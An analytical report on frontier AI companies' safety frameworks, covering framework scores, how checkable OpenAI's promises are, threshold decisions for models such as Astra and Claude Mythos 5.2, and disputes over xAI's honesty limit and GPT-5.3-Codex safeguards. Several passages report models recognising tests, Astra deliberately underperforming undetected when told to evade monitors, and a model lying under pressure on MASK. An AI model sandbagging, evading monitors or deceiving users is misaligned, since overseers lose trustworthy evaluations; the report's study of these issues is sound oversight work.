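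Internal audit was almost absent from the frameworks. Internal auditors work for the company, but not for the people whose work they review, and check whether its procedures operate in practice. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on involving such a function in AI risk. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for placing its framework under its general internal audit, although it doesn't say whether the auditors examine the risks themselves or only the paperwork. More companies promise some form of outside review. G42 commits to an annual external audit, and Anthropic promised a roughly annual review of whether it had followed its procedures.

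### How far to trust the scores

SaferAI scored whether a company had written down a commitment and how fully, but not whether the commitment was any good. A company could score well for a clearly defined threshold that was too high for any dangerous model to reach. It could also score well for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor who knows nothing about biology.

The scores don't measure conduct either. Amazon may well have internal auditors who examine its AI work, and its score would still be 0%. Another company may have a good framework that its staff ignore. Stelling and colleagues admit that outsiders can't tell these cases apart without independent audits. They argue that a low score still matters because companies ought to publish this information. That is a fair view of what companies should do, but it doesn't make a sparse framework evidence that a company takes few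 precautions.

The benchmark is also open to dispute. It comes from older industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, through an earlier paper that three of the study's six authors helped write. An aviation regulator can set a tolerable accident rate because investigators have recorded crashes for about a century. AI companies have no such record for engineered pandemics. Some of the zero scores may therefore mean that nobody knows how to do what the benchmark requires, which is why Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which ranked third.

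For a regulator, the largest limit may be that the scores don't measure legal compliance. SaferAI hasn't mapped its criteria onto the EU Code or California's SB 53, so a company that scored 8% may comply fully with SB 53 while one that scored 34% may not. The frameworks have also changed since the study scored them. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

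### A second opinion that isn't quite independent

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published another rating in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven outside experts each graded the areas they knew best. The five companies that appear in both ratings compare as follows.

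| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings agree except on Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues noticed a similar disagreement with earlier ratings and attributed it to scope, because other raters also count things like safety research and system cards, where Google DeepMind is strong. That explanation works for the Index as a whole but less well for its frameworks grade, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of SaferAI's evidence for that grade.

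Two other explanations fit better. The experts read newer material, up to 3 June 2026, by which time Google DeepMind had published version 3.1 and Meta had added provisions on loss of control. The experts could also weigh the indicators however they liked. Like SaferAI, they admired Meta's account of how attacks might unfold, but they marked Meta down for inadequate treatment of chemical and biological risks and for giving its board no power over releases. Both groups also gave Google DeepMind credit for matching its security measures to the RAND scale. So they mostly saw the same strengths but disagreed about how much each one should count.

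The shared evidence also makes their agreement on Anthropic and OpenAI weaker confirmation than it looks, because the panel may have missed any passage that SaferAI missed. A B- can't be compared with a score of 34%, since the two scales are unrelated. The experts used their own judgment to grade against absolute standards, and they gave a D- even to Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have published no framework, partly because both companies have safety teams.

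A framework can score well for precise wording and still commit the company to little, as the panel's comments on xAI show. xAI is unusually willing to put numbers in its framework, but the reviewers found that it names nobody with the authority to act on them, which leaves its thresholds "effectively non-binding". A regulator could check whether an xAI model had crossed a threshold, then find that xAI had not promised any specific response.

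### Testing whether anyone can check a promise

Scores are useful for comparing companies, but an enforcement case depends on single sentences. A regulator can test any sentence by asking which record would prove that the company had broken it, and who holds that record. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance framework it wrote for California and the EU, contains some promises that are very easy to check this way and others that are very hard to check.

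OpenAI commits to publishing a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update to its framework. Suppose that on 1 March it posts a new version that raises the threshold for its top level of cyber risk. If it has published no changelog by the end of 31 March, an investigator who knows nothing about AI can prove the breach with a saved copy of the old version, the new version and a dated copy of the website.

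OpenAI could still argue that the change wasn't "material". But it also promises to present material updates to a safety committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, so a regulator could check whether the change was on their agendas. If it was, OpenAI evidently thought the change was material at the time. The clause is probably this precise because SB 53 sets the same 30-day deadline, so lawmakers did more than OpenAI to make it easy to check.

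Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI promises to mitigate risks "to acceptable levels". If the remaining risk is higher than that, it won't deploy the model without further safeguards. This is a far more important promise than the changelog, and it is very hard to prove that OpenAI has broken it, because the framework never says what level is acceptable. It does mention more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but those figures describe the size of a harm and not its probability. The risk tiers describe what a model can do, which is a different matter from how much danger remains once the safeguards are on. (Whether OpenAI has actually placed its models in those tiers is a question about its conduct.)

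A disaster wouldn't prove a breach on its own, since unlikely events sometimes happen. A worried email from an engineer or a warning from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its assessments, wouldn't prove one either, because OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can accept a risk that its advisers would not. Few companies would create the kind of evidence needed, such as a pre-release record in which the people with authority concluded that the risk was unacceptable, followed by a release with no added safeguards.

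OpenAI partly avoids this problem by also promising to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. If a released model has no such document, OpenAI has broken that promise, whatever the true risk. A regulator can also check the conditions against later evidence. For example, if OpenAI had written that the risk was acceptable as long as a filter caught 99% of dangerous requests, and later tests showed it catching 90%, OpenAI would have to explain why the model was still in service despite failing a condition the company had set itself.

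The same test sorts the other promises in the document.

| What OpenAI promises | What would prove a breach | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| To publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update | Two versions of the text and no changelog | Anyone |
| To assess the framework at least once every 12 months | No completed assessment in that time | Someone with access to OpenAI's files |
| To decide every six months whether its most capable models in the EU need an updated model report | No record of a decision | Someone with access to OpenAI's files |
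| To document why a model's risks are acceptable | A released model with no justification on file | The AI Office, or someone with access to OpenAI's files |
| To reduce risks to acceptable levels | A finding that the risk was unacceptable, then a release without more safeguards | Probably only an insider |
| That it "may" ask outside experts for input | Nothing | Nobody |

A regulator can also compare a framework's wording with that of a law. According to METR's excerpts, signatories of the EU Code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk they identify, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI identifies four such risks, but it sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation and explains that its approach is still exploratory. This doesn't prove a breach, because the public document only summarizes what OpenAI gives the AI Office, but it does give the AI Office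 a reason to check first whether the full version includes those tiers.

### The case for leaving room for judgment

Vague wording surely suits companies sometimes, but there is also a serious argument for giving them discretion. Testers have to use indirect measures of danger, such as a score on questions about virology, and such a score is useful only as long as it rises and falls with the real danger.

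A dangerous model may score well below a fixed cutoff on a safety test, and no one can predict when this will happen. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, and more likely to exploit loopholes in the tests. If a company had promised to act on the score alone, it could release such a model without breaking its promise. A company that had kept the right to weigh all the evidence could hold the model back. OpenAI uses discretion in this cautious way when it treats a threshold as crossed because it can't rule that out.

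Fixed numbers can also produce false alarms. A quick test may flag a model that experts find harmless when they examine it properly. If the framework made a pause automatic, the company would bear a large cost for nothing. Its staff would learn to dread results near the threshold, and people tend to find reasons to doubt results they dread. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge a version of this worry, that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. Microsoft prefers thresholds in words for a milder reason, which is that they allow for differences between models while the science is still developing.

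This is a good argument against writing a single test score into a framework and treating it as final, but a weaker one for using the word "acceptable" without explaining how the company will judge what is acceptable. A company can keep its freedom to judge and still state beforehand what evidence it will look at, who will make the decision and what would change their minds. It can also record the decision on the day it makes it. It can do all this without knowing the true probability of a pandemic, and a later reader could then see whether the company followed its own reasoning or found a new reason once the release date was near.

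Scientific uncertainty also doesn't explain most of the gaps in governance that SaferAI found. A company can appoint an internal auditor without a better theory of bioweapons risk. All twelve companies also scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. A developer concerned about the danger of publishing sensitive results could make a narrow exception for them and still promise not to interfere with the rest.

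## How companies decide that a danger threshold has been reached

Every time companies test a major model, they use judgment to decide whether it has reached a danger threshold, because no test score translates directly into "reached" or "not reached". A regulator usually sees the decision and a summary of the reasons, but the decision's value as evidence depends on how the company made it.

### From threat scenario to verdict

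OpenAI's procedure, described in its Frontier Governance Framework, starts with threat scenarios, which are accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm. One might involve a person with some training in biology who keeps getting stuck while trying to make a known virus. Another might involve a well-funded team that lacks only one rare specialist. Testers would look for help with practical troubleshooting in the first case and original scientific judgment in the second. Because the scenario determines what testers look for, the tests cover only scenarios that someone has thought of.

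Companies leave some well-known scenarios largely untested. OpenAI points out that much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons is classified, so researchers can't fully study that danger outside a classified setting. The company concentrates on biology instead. A regulator therefore learns little from a system card that raises no concerns about nuclear weapons.

The testers then choose proxies, which are indirect measures of the danger in the scenario. For each proxy, OpenAI decides beforehand what score would indicate that the model *may* have reached the threshold. The framework doesn't give these scores.

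When a test result is near or above the cut-off, a company needs better evidence. OpenAI lists as possible sources attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, consultations with specialists, and expensive evaluations by outsiders. The final determination is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how far the company trusts its own tests. OpenAI's leadership then decides, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group.

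Suppose the cut-off on a biology test is 70 and a new model scores 74. Experts read its answers and find serious mistakes that the automatic grader missed, so the company's leadership decides that the model hasn't reached the threshold. That decision could be sound, or it could be a rationalisation, since experts who look hard enough will generally find some mistakes. If the company reports only that the threshold was "not reached", a regulator can't tell that the model scored above the cut-off.

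### Why a test can rule an ability out but not establish it

OpenAI states that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. ("Passing" here means that the model did well, which is the worrying result.)

A proxy test is usually easier than the task it stands in for, so failing it tends to be stronger evidence than passing it. A model that can't answer written questions about a laboratory procedure is unlikely to be much help to a novice carrying it out. If the model answers them all correctly, it might be a great help, but the novice might still fail because of clumsy hands, contaminated samples or asking the model the wrong questions.

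A low test score can be strong evidence that a model is below a danger threshold, but only if an attacker needs the ability being tested and the score reflects the best the model can do. The second condition is hard to meet because better instructions, extra tools or more computing time can raise the score without any change to the model. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do in the real world.

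A test score shows the least a model can do, which makes it hard to use tests to rule out dangerous abilities. If a model scores 40 on a test where 60 would cause concern, the result is reassuring only if anyone is unlikely to get the model to score 60. A company therefore needs a safety margin, and has to guess how large to make it. OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving a size.

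A model that recognises a test, as more of them now do, might also hold back, and its low score would then reflect that choice rather than its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of Astra, reports that when the company pushed the model to evade its monitors in tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected. Because OpenAI told the model to do this, the result doesn't show that Astra holds back on its own, only that the company might not notice if a model did. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

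High scores don't suffer from this problem, because a model can pretend to fail at a hard task but can't pretend to solve it. Testers still have to check high scores, since a model can cheat or remember the answer from its training. As models get better at recognising tests, evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability gets worse, while evidence that it has one stays about as good as it was.

### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

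OpenAI's Astra went through both kinds of verdict within a month. In early August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed large gains in cybersecurity and in working independently on code. Together with experts' assessments, these led OpenAI to conclude on 6 August that it couldn't rule out abilities at its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level in either of two ways:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
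- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

At this stage, OpenAI had not claimed that Astra could do either, and it acted only because it was unsure. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of its work as an agent, including during training. It also told Axios that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

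The formal designation came on 1 September and rested on different evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, between June and August. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Experts then set Astra to work on a well-defended browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and combined them into complete attacks.

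The threshold is whether the model can break into well-defended systems, and experts watched it break into two. That comes much closer to establishing an ability than a proxy test usually can. The test was safe because it used real browser software in an isolated laboratory. A company can't safely run the equivalent test in biology, which would mean having someone build a pathogen to see whether the model's instructions work. A regulator should therefore expect better evidence for a cyber threshold than for a biological one, and be less patient with a company that has only indirect evidence about cyber abilities.

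OpenAI still had to use judgment. Its threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", but the published account describes only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI concluded from those results that the model could do the same to "many" systems, which seems reasonable given how it performed elsewhere. Another company could have argued from the same evidence that its model fell short of the threshold.

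OpenAI's caution in August also had practical value. If it had waited for positive proof, the stricter controls would have arrived up to 25 days later, while staff continued to train and use a model that turned out to be over the threshold. For a regulator that wants to prevent harm, "we cannot rule it out" is a good reason to act, even though it is a fairly weak claim about the model.

OpenAI's decision to release Astra also depended on its safeguards. When it designated Astra as Critical, the company stated that these safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI didn't explain what refusal rate would have been too low. It also has filters and monitoring to catch what gets past the model's own refusals, and it limited access to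 the most advanced cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company declined to give a specific time frame for the broader release. It released the model two days later, which left outsiders almost no time to examine the designation first.

### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the novel-weapons threshold

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts behind *novel* weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

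Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model's help, and graders scored their reports. One problem concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria, and so presumably a safe substitute for more dangerous ones), and another concerned rare-earth metals. The results, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's system card, were mixed.

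| Suggests a strong model | Suggests a model below CB-2 |
|---|---|
| 13 of 16 participants on the bacteriophage problem, and 14 of 16 on the rare-earth problem, thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |
| Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 | The model overestimated how new its ideas were |
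| The highest-rated report came from a team of bacteriophage experts using the model | It cited research with only a shallow connection to the problem |

Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter. This is a sensible basis for its decision, because a rare expert's contribution to a team is largely judgment. A model with no judgment hasn't replaced that expert, even if it saves everyone three weeks of reading.

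Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks, because graders' estimates and participants' opinions about what they could have done without help aren't measurements. The teams also reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's abilities. The low feasibility scores are therefore a lower bound, since the same model might produce better reports without further training if better software removed those problems.

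Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the model is below the CB-2 threshold. He sees a modest improvement on earlier models and thinks it unlikely that this one step crossed the threshold. But he asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold", and describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he isn't convinced it would give advance warning of a model that improves suddenly, perhaps because someone finds a way around the weaknesses that limit current models.

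The worry is fair because Anthropic's verdicts over the previous months had relied on the same kind of weakness and had become less certain. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to that model's system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, relied partly on the model's lack of improvement on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. If those weaknesses have a common cause, one advance could remove several of them at once.

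The method is also slow. MCNAIR, an outside group, examined the public evidence for the Mythos 5.1 decision. Its *Review of the CB risk determination* notes that Anthropic relies heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work, and finds that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Human exercises are probably better evidence, since the threshold is about replacing people. But a company can't easily repeat them whenever someone releases a better tool, and an outsider can hardly repeat them at all.

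Anthropic hedges against misjudging whether its model has reached a danger threshold. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version, Claude Fable 5.2, has strong safeguards for biology, while Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. A mistaken judgement would therefore matter most for the vetted users and for anyone who stole the model.

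A numerical threshold wouldn't end such arguments. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic supported its finding on AI research partly by reporting that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and potentially by as much as 3. Mowshowitz rejects the company's "not reached" verdict on this threshold. In a separate review of the model, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. With an estimate so close to 2, whether there has been a sustained doubling depends on how one measures the pace and what counts as "sustained".

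### What a trial with 153 novices can settle

The lower biological thresholds, such as CB-1 and OpenAI's "High", concern how much a model helps novices, so researchers can run an uplift trial instead of relying on expert opinion.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether access to mid-2025 AI models helped 153 novices complete biology tasks in a real laboratory. Without random assignment, the keenest or most skilled people might have chosen to use the models, and the researchers would have mistaken their skill for the models' help. Access made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks.

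This result is a useful corrective to written tests, because a model can do well on questions about laboratory work and still not get a beginner through it. But a trial that finds "no significant difference" may have missed a real one. Suppose that 10% of people would finish the tasks without a model and 20% would finish with one (these rates are invented). A trial of 153 people, split into two equal groups, would detect that doubling only about four times in ten. A regulator might well care about a doubling, particularly if thousands of people have access to the model.

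The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since. It is also of little use for judging CB-2, because it tested beginners on core laboratory tasks, not whether a model can replace a rare specialist in a well-funded team. The trial doesn't show that companies were wrong to add safeguards in 2025. They added them because they couldn't rule the danger out, and a trial of this size doesn't quite rule it out either.

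### The pressure to find nothing

The difficulties described so far would affect even a company with no stake in whether a threshold has been reached. Holden Karnofsky has described how having that stake feels from inside a company. He helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the rewriting of its policy. He published his account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day the new policy came out in February, stressing that the views were his and not the company's.

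Most people understood the old policy to require protection against hackers working for governments once a model crossed the higher thresholds for weapons or AI research. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection within about two years except by pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he thought it would benefit the public little because competitors would carry on. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track.

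Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls. Both that judgment and his account of the pressure on the company need some discounting. He works for Anthropic, and he was arguing for a policy change that he had led, so describing strong pressure under the old policy helped his case. Still, employees rarely volunteer that their employer had strong reasons to get a safety finding wrong, and the incentive is clear even without his testimony. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the new policy and notes that it could give a misleading picture of the risk.

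Such pressure can affect the decision without anyone lying. A team might rerun a test after an alarming score but not after a comforting one, or give more weight to the expert who was unimpressed, and each choice could be defensible on its own. There is plenty of room for such choices in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", where a company can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from novices was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

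Anthropic has since dropped the implied promise to pause, so it had less at stake in the Mythos 5.2 decision. Karnofsky expects companies to find it easier to be honest when a finding doesn't trigger consequences they consider unreasonable. He is probably right, but this leaves regulators with a difficult trade-off. A threshold that requires more of a company offers more protection if the company reports honestly, but it also puts more pressure on the company to report dishonestly. Laws that penalise companies for breaking their own frameworks could bring back some of that pressure.

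### How much a verdict is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, can show how much this pressure matters. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that before a company announces anything, a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the company's new model is above some threshold. Suppose also that the company says "not reached" for 95% of the models that are below the threshold and, mistakenly, for 20% of the models that are above it.

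Of 1,000 such models, 300 would be above the threshold and 700 below. The company would say "not reached" for 60 of the 300 and 665 of the 700, or 725 in all. Since 60 of those 725 are above the threshold, a "not reached" statement lowers the chance that a model is above it from 30% to about 8%. The company would say "reached" for the other 240 models above the threshold and 35 below it, so a "reached" statement raises the chance to 240 out of 275, or about 87%.

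Now put the company under pressure, so that it says "not reached" for 60% of the models above the threshold. It now misses 180 of the 300. "Not reached" covers 845 models, 180 of them dangerous, and the chance falls only to 21%. "Reached" still raises it to 77%. Pressure to find nothing does most of its damage to the reassuring statement, and a company that admits to a dangerous ability against its own interest remains fairly believable. (A company that wanted to advertise how powerful its model was would have the opposite bias.)

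A company can also follow a more cautious rule and declare the threshold reached whenever real doubt remains. Suppose it then says "not reached" for only half of the models below the threshold and 2% of those above it.

| How the company decides | "Not reached" when the model is below | "Not reached" when the model is above | Chance of being above after "not reached" | Chance of being above after "reached" |
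|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judgment, few misses | 95% | 20% | 8% | 87% |
| Best judgment, under pressure | 95% | 60% | 21% | 77% |
| "Reached" whenever doubt remains | 50% | 2% | 2% | 46% |

Under the cautious rule, a finding of "not reached" becomes very reassuring, but "reached" means little more than that the company isn't sure. Over half of the models the rule flags are harmless, but it misses only 6 dangerous models in 1,000 instead of 60 or 180. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the safeguards cost and how bad a miss would be.

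The same word can therefore mean quite different things. OpenAI's August statement about Astra belongs in the bottom row. Its September designation is much stronger evidence, because it was based on attacks that experts had watched the model carry out. Anthropic treats some models as having reached CB-1 because it can't rule that out, but for CB-2 it has said "not reached" while admitting doubt. Its CB-2 verdicts therefore belong in one of the upper rows, and a regulator shouldn't apply the 2% figure to them.

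The regulator's starting estimate also matters, and it should rise as models improve. If the regulator began at 60% instead of 30%, a "not reached" verdict would leave a 24% chance of danger if it came from the company with few misses, and a 49% chance if it came from the company under pressure. Repeated "not reached" verdicts on increasingly strong models don't build confidence the way repeated independent tests would, because the same blind spot could have caused all of them.

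A regulator could start to replace these invented numbers with real ones. Companies keep their old models, so an outside assessor could retest a model that a company had cleared a year earlier, using the best tools and instructions now available, and see whether it was still below the threshold. A few dozen retests would give a rough idea of how often companies had wrongly concluded that a threshold was not reached. The retests would miss any ability that the new tests also failed to draw out, so the true error rate could be higher than the estimate but not lower.

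## Whether companies have kept their published commitments

A company can judge its thresholds carefully and still not do what it promised when a model reaches one. Researchers have checked one early set of promises company by company. For later promises, much of the public evidence comes from a few disputed model releases, in which outsiders compared a clause in the company's framework with the company's own account of what it did.

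### What companies could show for their 2023 promises

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the evidence on whether all 16 kept them.

The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what the companies had published up to the end of 2024, and didn't count press reports or leaks. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the commitment required, and 0 if they didn't.

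The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero on that commitment, and none got full marks.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept a commitment. It does not prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish anything. A company could have protected its model weights very well and still scored zero because it did not disclose how. It would have had a reasonable motive for secrecy, since detailed descriptions of security measures help attackers. Some of the companies with zeros hardly develop their own models, so they had few weights to protect.

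Zeros on public reporting deserve more weight than other zeros, because a company can't keep a promise to publish without outsiders being able to see it. Two of OpenAI's five zeros were for public reporting. The researchers found no adequate report of its flagship model's limitations or of the uses it was suited to. Either they missed a document, they applied too strict a standard, or OpenAI didn't keep its commitments.

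Some of the scores of 1 are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, although only eight of the 16 made models that produce them. Leaving out that commitment lowers the overall average to slightly under half. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did other things that worked against the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

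The two people who scored each indicator initially agreed on 76% of the scores. That is not high for yes-or-no questions, on which random answers would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments, which did not define what would count as, for example, "advancing privacy". The White House also had not set up any way to monitor what the companies did. The researchers recommend that companies making such commitments publish a report, perhaps six months later, on what they did about each one.

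### xAI's limit on lying

Promises in safety frameworks can be easier to check, because companies publish test results with many of their models and anyone can compare the results with the framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that describes itself as a watchdog, does this for the major AI companies. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, sets out its findings on OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. (Its complaint about Anthropic is that the company changed its rules, not that it broke them.)

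In some of these cases, both sides accept the main facts but disagree about what the clause means, so they dispute whether the company breached it. In others, outsiders cannot tell whether there was a breach, because only the company has the facts that would settle the matter. In the case against xAI, the meaning of the clause is not in dispute and the deciding facts are public.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, contains an unusually exact condition for releasing a model: a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test that asks a model something neutrally and then asks again while pressing it to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it. Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a model that the company was releasing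 to business customers and through partners.

xAI doesn't mention the limit in the card. It says that it built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". But the framework has no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledges in the card that it ran the usual tests because people can use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model. Gallagher adds that a model that edits files and runs commands on its own arguably poses more risk of loss of control than a chatbot.

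xAI broke this commitment. Its best defence is that the framework reserves the right to change its approach, but xAI didn't change the limit. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote four months later to comply with California's law, repeats it word for word. No regulator could have fined xAI under SB 53 for the August release, which came before the law took effect.

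The breach is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the model was. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* treats the release as a violation but also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI attributed the high score to having trained the model to answer every request that didn't show clear criminal intent. A model that lies when a user wants it to will score high on MASK even if it has no plans of its own. It may be worth fining xAI for breaking its promise, but the breach doesn't show regulators that the model was dangerous.

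A later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, narrowly met the company's threshold with a score of 49%, according to Gallagher. That counts as keeping the commitment. However, one would expect the same result if a company had worked on the score until it passed, and an outsider can't distinguish that from a real improvement in honesty.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, uses a modified version of MASK, which makes the results harder to compare with the original limit. The passage on loss of control in the June version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) mentions neither MASK nor any number. The earlier commitment produced the clearest breach on record, but nobody could prove that xAI had broken the current one.

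xAI had also missed an earlier date. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from 10 February, planned an updated version within three months, and the company took more than six. In the meantime it released Grok 4 without any safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. It is hard to say whether that broke the draft, which applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI didn't say which those were.

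### GPT-5.3-Codex and "long-range autonomy"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI lists several requirements for models at that level, including safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by its own staff. The worry is that a model good at hacking might get round its developer's controls.

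*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards, and therefore of breaking California's law. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It argued that the safeguards are necessary only when a model has both High cyber ability and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy.

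OpenAI had made the same argument in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model. In a note, the company said it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and would clarify the intended meaning in a later version.

The framework's wording partly supports both readings. In the requirements table, the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the column that describes the risk, but the column that lists the safeguards has no such condition. A separate table lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model with High abilities, which fits OpenAI's reading fairly well.

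Another passage in OpenAI's framework doesn't fit this interpretation well. It describes arguments that OpenAI might use in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm, and one of them is that the model can't act autonomously. By that reasoning, a model with little autonomy should still have a safeguards report, though a short and easy one.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the text didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. All of them were writing after the accusation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, is better evidence because nobody was yet arguing about a particular model. It gives the clause the same reading as the Midas Project does, but qualifies it with "probably". So there was some ambiguity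 before February 2026, but the more natural reading went against OpenAI.

If that reading is right, OpenAI has largely conceded the rest. According to the system card, OpenAI monitors all internal use of Codex through the company's standard software, but it reviews the model's actions after they happen. OpenAI acknowledges that this doesn't prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal use would require.

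OpenAI's own reading depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, but in the system card the company admits that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies, such as a public benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The company told Nolan that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result. But according to the same card, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This is not the same as running an attack without direction, but it is still a reason for concern.

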